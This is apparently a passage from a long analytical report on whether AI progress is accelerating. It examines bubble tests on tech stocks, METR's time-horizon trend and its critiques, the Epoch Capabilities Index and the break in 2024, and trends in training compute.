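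Chen and colleagues simulated prices with no bubble, in which a new technology raises dividend growth for a while and then matures. At the 5% level, the standard PSY procedure falsely detected a bubble in 93% of cases for detrended log prices and in all cases for price-dividend ratios. These detections aren't reliable evidence of accelerating technology either, because the approach of a long-expected gain can be enough to make a price rise faster and faster.

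To separate the effect of technology from speculation, Chen and colleagues estimated how the Nasdaq moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology from 2006 to 2019. They used this relationship to predict prices for 2020–2025, then tested the gap between actual and predicted prices. The test statistic was −0.275, well short of the 1.810 needed for significance even at the 10% level. Actual prices averaged about 17% below the predictions, so by this measure technology more than explained the boom.

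That doesn't rule out a bubble. High share prices make it easier for companies to pay for new computers and research, so a bubble can raise the investment that appears to justify it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the result only as a limit on how much explosive growth is left unexplained. The relationship was also unstable, with a 1% rise in technology investment accompanying a 0.5% rise in share prices in 1975–1990 but a 2.1% rise in 2006–2019. Among the Magnificent Seven, a similar adjustment removed three of the four original alarms, but Tesla's remained and Apple gained a new one.

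Maghyereh and Awartani found that the alarms were more likely when forecasts of company earnings were high, which fits rising expectations. Alarms were also more likely when trading was heavy, credit was easy and investors were optimistic, which fits speculation.

Investors' expectations of AI also differ from AI capability. If investors already expect progress to speed up, the acceleration may not move prices when it arrives. If competition forces developers to pass the benefits on to customers, capability can improve faster without raising profits. A company's share price also reflects its whole business. Tesla's longest alarm, for example, came in 2020–21, before the release of ChatGPT, when the company was mainly a carmaker.

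These tests did not include the companies closest to the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, and as Stella explains, investors in private companies negotiate a valuation at each funding round. A few negotiated prices a year would give an explosive-root test even fewer data points than the record of model releases.

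## METR's time horizons and the shape of the curve

METR's time horizon measures AI capability far more directly than share prices do, and analysts have argued at length about whether its growth is accelerating.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives AI models a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It rates each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

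The human times are biased in both directions. Contractors earn a bonus for beating everyone else who tries the same task, which pushes the times down, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). But contractors know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for that reason.

A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

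p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

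These probabilities are averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of h for each frontier model against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

### A faster trend, and a different set of tasks

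In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line in raw minutes or a hyperbola. That was evidence against hyperbolic growth, an extreme kind of superexponential growth, but not against a slope break or a gentler upward bend.

In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025, down from 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

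METR (2026) then released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and got these doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gave them:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using original estimates for the oldest models |
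| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either version of METR's task suite, growth since 2024 looks about twice as fast as the long-run trend, but the size of the speed-up depends on the tasks. In the newer version, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 is a fifth shorter, so the growth rate is about a quarter higher, mainly because METR changed the test. Time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

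The revision affects whether the speed-up looks statistically significant. The interval for models since 2023 includes the long-run doubling time of 196 days with the original suite, but not with the new one. This comparison isn't a proper test for a slope break, because the long-run trend includes the same recent models, and an analyst who tries several starting years needs a stricter threshold. Still, detecting a speed-up this way isn't very reliable if the result depends on which tasks METR chose to add.

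*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks in the same proportion shifts the logged horizons up or down without changing the slope of the trend.

An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out in this way. If METR's times were right for short tasks but double the true values for day-long ones, the frontier would seem to gain an extra doubling as models moved from short tasks to long ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured.

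The next table gives the 50% horizons of several notable models. The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 release. METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March, and the last two rows give later figures. The Opus 4.5 row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the Opus 4.6 row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The final column converts the width of each interval into months of progress, at a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days).

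| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | 7 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 16 |

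These intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. METR tests all the models on largely the same tasks, so their estimates share some of that error, and comparisons between models are more precise than the intervals suggest.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. That is between the doubling times Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 (4.3 months) and since 2024 (2.9 months). Going from 4.9 hours to about 40 in a year is three doublings, or one every four months. Neither figure suggests that growth in time horizons sped up again during 2026, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

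### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results with a Bayesian model from educational testing. The model treats AI systems like students and tasks like exam questions. It estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each task, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss then let ability follow one of four curves over time:

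- a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons
- a quadratic curve, which bends upward
- a power law, which can bend either way
- a saturating curve, which levels off.

All four predicted the models' successes and failures about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. These are the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches two thresholds, with 95% intervals:

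| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The intervals for the one-month threshold overlap a good deal. Reaching it in the summer of 2028 would fit both steady exponential growth and an accelerating quadratic curve, so even two more years of data might not distinguish them. Epoch AI had similar trouble when it compared eight curves on other measures of capability.

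The data do provide some information about the curve's shape. When Moss fitted the power law, which could have bent downward, the estimates didn't support growth slower than exponential. But when Moss tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, the estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contain almost no information about an asymptote. This is what we would expect from Ord's argument.

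Moss's main analysis covers only the models in Time Horizon 1.1, which leaves out most of the older trend. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that results going back to 2019 might rule out some of the curves. When Moss added those results, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but none followed a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Moss didn't fit a line with a slope break, which might have fitted better. If the trend did change then, Greenblatt's August 2025 estimate came about fourteen months after the change and still showed a speed-up of only about 50%.

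Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's result came from including tasks without measured human times, whose estimated lengths are very noisy. This dispute matters less for detecting acceleration than for deciding how much work to hand to an AI, since it mostly concerns the level of the horizon and not its growth.

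### A predicted plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that a plateau is coming, based partly on a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, that they fitted to the 15 frontier models in METR's original data. The data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

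That difference is less impressive than it looks. The sigmoid has an extra parameter, which helps it fit the data. The errors are also measured in raw minutes, so the most capable models dominate the total. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225 to the squared error, while overestimating a five-minute horizon by a factor of two adds 25. The exponential was fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to replace it with their own.

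A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons METR had measured around June 2025 were about 100 minutes, so the fitted curve implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, but its interval extended down to 110 minutes, below the implied ceiling, so that model alone couldn't refute the curve. The result for Opus 4.6 was enough to refute it, because the lower bound of its interval is 5.3 hours. By November 2026 the frontier horizon was about a work week, more than ten times the implied ceiling.

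The paper's second model is harder to reject. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026, so it allows rapid growth well into 2026. Growth should then slow unless a new breakthrough adds a third component. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in November, but a slowdown would be hard to detect only five months after the second inflection point.

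### When ten times longer isn't equally hard

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Going from 3 to 30 minutes should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the straight line with a curve that could rise at different rates for different task lengths.

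The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical 25-minute task is only slightly harder for AI systems than a typical 3-minute one, so extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested the method on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and it predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

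An uneven relationship like this can create an acceleration or hide one. Suppose that ability rises by one unit every four months, and that reaching the next tenfold increase takes one unit on the easy stretches and three on the hard one:

| Stretch | Ability needed | Time taken | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 1 unit | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3 units | 12 months | 3.6 months |
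| 5 to 50 hours | 1 unit | 4 months | 1.2 months |

The horizon's growth rate falls by two-thirds and later triples, even though ability rises steadily. A slope-break test would correctly detect the change in growth rate, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that AI progress had accelerated. If ability had instead started rising three times as fast once the horizon reached 30 minutes, the horizon would have kept doubling every 1.2 months on the hard stretch, so the test would have missed the acceleration.

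This probably doesn't explain the faster trend in METR's published figures, because METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch and each model's estimate depends on its results on tasks of every length. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons match their own estimates of ability almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's plot therefore seems to track ability quite well, even where it gets the time horizon wrong. This may not continue on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that difficulty might flatten or steepen again beyond one day, and that checks based on a straight-line model wouldn't detect the change.

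Time horizons could grow superexponentially even if AI ability rises at a steady rate, because long projects can often be divided into shorter tasks. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour task among several workers, but can and usually do divide a year-long project. If long tasks are mostly collections of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Its time horizon would then rise towards infinity after only a modest gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months, but even partial success would make the horizon grow superexponentially.

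### How precision is lost near the ceiling

The most useful tasks for measuring a model are those it completes about half the time. A task it nearly always completes shows little about how far its ability exceeds what the task requires. In the logistic model, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. For a model with a 64-hour horizon and GPT-5's value of β, an attempt at a 64-hour task gives about twice as much information as one at an eight-hour task, and eight times as much as one at a one-hour task. As models improve, most of the suite therefore becomes less useful, and the estimate depends on the few longest tasks.

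Those are also the tasks whose human times METR knows least about. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, only five had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The statistician who replied to Moss recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

The problem became clear with Claude Opus 4.6. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because so few tasks were still beyond the model, METR couldn't set much of an upper limit on its ability. The interval for its time horizon runs from less than half the central estimate to 5.5 times that estimate.

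An estimate this wide is of little help in detecting acceleration. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon should have risen from 4.9 to about 7.3 hours. The central estimate of 12 hours implies a doubling time of less than two months, so the pace of progress seemed to have more than doubled. But the interval easily includes 7.3 hours. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 would allow doubling times from about 20 days to almost two years.

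In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. In November the reported figure was about a work week, close to the 80th percentile of the January forecast. The year wasn't over and the tasks had changed, but so far the higher guess looks like an overreaction to one noisy measurement. However, Cotra said at the time that the 12-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally, and also cited other evidence.

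METR reported in early 2026 that even the expanded suite was "now nearly saturated" (*Progress Report*, 2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that METR's trend line leaves out models above that limit, and it follows the same rule. This keeps unreliable estimates out of the trend but also removes the newest and most capable models, where an acceleration would show up first. A test on the remaining models can only detect an acceleration that began before the frontier reached 16 hours.

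The series also went several months without new data. According to Metavert, as of 6 October 2026 METR's page had no logged update since 8 May. The page had listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time horizon. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic in October was about twice as fast as before, but the public time horizon series had no new data that could have shown this.

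METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addressed the ceiling with a new task suite. Newsroom America reports that the suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original. Longer tasks restore some precision, but changing the suite can itself change the estimated growth rate. In January 2026, a change of suite alone raised the estimate by about a quarter. To separate a real acceleration from the effect of the new tasks, METR would need to run enough older models on them, but older models fail nearly all of the longest ones.

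The update also tested models on work that calls for judgment, and they did much worse on it. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Progress on tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide to progress on research as a whole.

Data from inside AI companies raise the same doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures for real work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect a test for acceleration, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

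Measures without a task ceiling can also diverge from the capability measures. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, broke from their earlier trend in 2026, while the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, did not. METR suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, the small units of text they produce one at a time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

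## Composite capability indices

METR's trend is based on one suite of tasks, and the strongest models keep becoming too capable for it to measure well. A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can add new benchmarks as models master the old ones. The ECI uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI has used the index more than once to examine whether progress has sped up.

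### Turning many benchmarks into one score

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI with this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. METR's curve for time horizons has the same form, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

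Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 73%, and model B has taken only a hard one and scored 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, A's capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and B's capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, so its capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder, and B is 10 points more capable than A, although they never took the same test.

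Real benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has about the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores, not release dates. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and excludes models with fewer than four informative scores. In 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) recommends this version for its better-justified uncertainty estimates.

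Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The number of points gained per year has no meaning by itself, but a change in that number indicates faster or slower progress. Scores shift when Epoch AI refits the index. For example, its estimate for GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 in an early analysis to 153.3 in September 2026. That increase equals about a month of progress at the recent pace, enough to matter in an analysis of only a few new models.

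### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI's first search for an acceleration in the ECI covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 points, tried 5,000 dates for the break between them, and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

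Two standard measures that penalise extra parameters favoured the break, by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. But both count the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is a light penalty for a search over thousands of dates. The improvement in fit corresponds to a test statistic of about 9, slightly above Andrews's threshold of about 8.7 for a shift in a single average at an unknown date, so the evidence looks moderate. This comparison is rough because a bend in a trend needs a somewhat different threshold, and 17 data points are few for either threshold.

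Epoch AI's estimates of the size and date of the break were also highly uncertain. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the one for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The date interval ends before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

This may be because the two lines had to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and also began rising faster, connected lines can fit the jump only by starting the steeper part too early. Epoch AI's later estimates, which allow separate lines, put the reasoning models about 4.7 points above the older trend in September 2024. Those two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. Fitting connected lines to a jump in September can therefore produce an apparent change in slope in the spring.

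The old growth rate of 8 points a year is less certain than the new one because it averages a rapid rise and a near standstill. The frontier rose from 104.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, and then gained less than one point in the following year. The early scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's 90% interval was 114.6 to 132.7, and Epoch AI advised caution about every estimate from before 2023. Leaving out the pre-2023 models did not substantially change Epoch AI's conclusions, but it left little more than a year of data on the old trend.

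### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's more thorough April 2026 study covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. For the last two, Epoch AI applied item response theory to individual questions or tasks rather than to one average score per benchmark.

It prepared each dataset in four ways, because the choice of models and dates can affect the apparent pace:

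- every model that set a record when it came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records
- a daily series that carries the current record forward until a new model beats it
- a daily series that draws a straight line from each record to the next.

The last of these prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

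Epoch AI then fitted eight curves, where y is the index and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | Growth it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | A jump and a new constant rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | A new constant rate, if the data favour it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
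| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI constrained the last five curves so they could not bend downward. The comparison could therefore distinguish steady progress from several kinds of acceleration, but it wasn't designed to detect a gradual slowdown.

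Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted later results, then added one observation and repeated. Extra parameters give a curve no automatic advantage, because it is scored only on data it wasn't fitted to. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI measured errors over several horizons of up to 12 months and chose the six-month horizon in advance as the main one.

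The next table reproduces one step of this procedure. It compares predictions from three of the curves, fitted to the records up to GPT-5 in August 2025, with the four records of the following six months. The scores are Epoch AI's from September 2026, plus the earlier estimate of 118.6 for GPT-3.5.

| Record | Actual ECI | Line for reasoning models | Single line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
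| GPT-5 Pro, Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 152.6 | 147.9 | 154.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 154.2 | 149.0 | 157.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 | 149.6 | 158.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 157.3 | 151.1 | 162.5 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The single line is too low every time because the slow early years lower its slope. The quadratic is too high because it extrapolates the change in 2024 as continuing acceleration. The line for reasoning models comes closest.

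The reasoning split also predicted best over all the windows across the three measures that had accelerated (the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index). The single line predicted best for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark may not reward recent training methods, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of earlier data.

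Epoch AI tested how robust the rankings were by leaving out one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days in the daily series. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. With 20 observations or fewer, leaving out one influential AI model is enough to add another curve to the set. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not as a formal test. Several upward-bending curves performed well on individual metrics.

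The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models also benefits from hindsight. By 2026, Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had mattered and which models to put in that group, but in June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a line to. The piecewise line, whose breakpoint is estimated from the data, is closer to what an analyst could use in real time.

### Straight lines since 2024

Epoch AI estimated in its September 2026 update that the ECI frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch described the newer trend as linear. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, which is enough for a rough check of whether the pace kept rising.

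Lines fitted separately to the first six records and the last seven have slopes of about 14 and 18 points a year, a ratio of 1.3. Moving GPT-5 from the first group to the second changes the slopes to 14.4 and 16.7, a ratio of 1.16. Because moving one model roughly halves the apparent acceleration, the data can't establish that growth accelerated, but they can't rule out a modest acceleration either.

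A later record also fits the straight line. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's trend, extended from June, reaches 165 at the end of August and 168 in mid-November (90% range about 164 to 174). GPT-6 Astra's score therefore gives no sign of a second break in the overall frontier, although individual companies may have sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 break mainly to OpenAI and finds a similar one at Anthropic in late 2025.

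The simplest reading is that a change of method produced a jump and a single break in the slope. Reasoning models were part of that change, but Epoch AI points out that developers also began using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and more computation when models answer questions. These changes came within a few months of each other, so it's impossible to tell from the trend how much each contributed. The trend also doesn't establish the continuing acceleration that a self-reinforcing takeoff would produce.

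### Could the benchmarks have produced the break?

The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them good targets for reinforcement learning, and developers have concentrated on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Even within these fields, the choice of benchmarks matters. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to recalculate the index for one subject. Using this method, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall but higher on software engineering. An index that gained many new mathematics benchmarks could therefore rise faster without any change in the models.

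High scores also don't guarantee good work outside benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the ECI and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This limits what a rise in the index can establish, but a measurement at one time doesn't show that progress on such work is slow.

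The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. Benchmark designers write tests that distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the capabilities they measure. Around the time reasoning models appeared, designers also released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the subjects that suited those models.

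Suppose models steadily gain 6 points a year in general knowledge and 14 in reasoning. If early benchmarks test mostly knowledge and later ones mostly reasoning, the index will speed up from 6 to 14 points a year, even though neither skill has accelerated. Item response theory adjusts for the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, but a single capability score can't show that the mix of skills tested has changed.

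The essay's evidence for this is suggestive. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Epoch AI found no break in WeirdML, which has a shallow slope. The slopes vary less sharply in the mathematics index, which seems to have a smaller break than the ECI. But a few benchmarks can fit such a pattern by coincidence.

METR's time horizons might share the problem. Its original suite combined very short software tasks with longer ones, and score growth sped up at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. If success on the longer tasks depends more sharply on ability, steady improvement could look like acceleration. The agreement between the ECI and time horizons would then be weaker evidence than it seems, because both moved from simple tests to reasoning tests at about the same time. Ho and colleagues found a strong correlation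 between their capability scores and the logarithm of time horizons (R² = 0.85), but two measures with the same distortion would also correlate strongly.

GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning, scored 137.6 in February 2025, two months after o1 scored 142.7. A change of tests over time can't easily explain a gap between models released so close together, so at least part of the jump is probably real. Tests that favour reasoning could still have exaggerated it.

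The change in slope is more doubtful. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, but then by 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025. Non-reasoning models had therefore sped up as well, which the average of 6 points a year does not show. This could be due to new benchmarks, better training methods, or an overestimate of GPT-4 that made the following year look too slow. Whatever the cause, the new pace of 14 points a year is a much smaller increase over 11 than over 6.

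### A break reported more than a year late

Ho and colleagues reported the April 2024 break in November 2025, about 19 months after it happened and 14 months after the first reasoning models came out. METR had raised the possibility of a faster trend in time horizons in March 2025. The study with eight curves came out in April 2026, two years after the estimated break.

Much of this delay arose because Epoch AI did not introduce the ECI until October 2025, rather than because of statistics. If the index had existed in 2024, the jump would have been visible much sooner. In December 2024, o1 scored about 3.5 points above the top of the 90% range that Epoch AI's later analysis gives for a new non-reasoning record at that time.

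The steeper slope would have taken longer to confirm. By April 2025, four record-setting reasoning models gave a slope of about 16 points a year with a standard error of 3, which was too uncertain to trust with so few points. By August, six records gave a slope of 14 with a standard error of 1.5, clearly above the old average of 6. An analyst with today's index would have needed about three months from the first reasoning models to notice the jump, and seven to eleven months to be reasonably confident of the new slope. Ho and colleagues' simulated alarm was faster but gave frequent false alarms.

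## Training compute, economic output and AI revenue

A capability index can speed up just because its benchmarks changed. Training compute, economic output and revenue don't have that problem, because they are measured in natural units (operations, goods and dollars) and have no ceiling. Some of these series go back decades or even millennia. But AI companies keep many of the figures secret, statisticians revise others months later, and it isn't certain that any of them would respond early in a takeoff.

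### How fast training compute grows

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the computation used to train 15 well-known AI systems. The computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in a little over five years. When a system's paper described the network in enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. The two methods differed by only 7% for AlexNet, an image-recognition network and the first system in the series. The researchers aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

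A later addendum extended the record back to 1959. Compute had doubled roughly every two years before 2012, so the growth rate rose about sevenfold after that. A slope break that large is easy to detect once the data exist, but someone had to reconstruct the figures from published papers, and OpenAI reported the faster trend about six years after it began.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems and found more moderate growth:

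| Period | Models | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Sep 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The date of the first break is still uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues saw no discontinuity around it, and they got nearly the same results whether they started the faster trend in 2010 or 2012.

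Sevilla and colleagues disagree with OpenAI mainly about the largest models. From late 2015, beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others used. Sevilla and colleagues treat these models as a separate trend that started much higher and then grew more slowly. Over almost the same years that OpenAI studied, one line through all their data gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Without the large models, the doubling time is 4.5 months. On this reading, OpenAI's line was steeper partly because it included a jump in compute. AlphaGo Zero was also at the very end of OpenAI's series, where a single point has the most influence on the slope.

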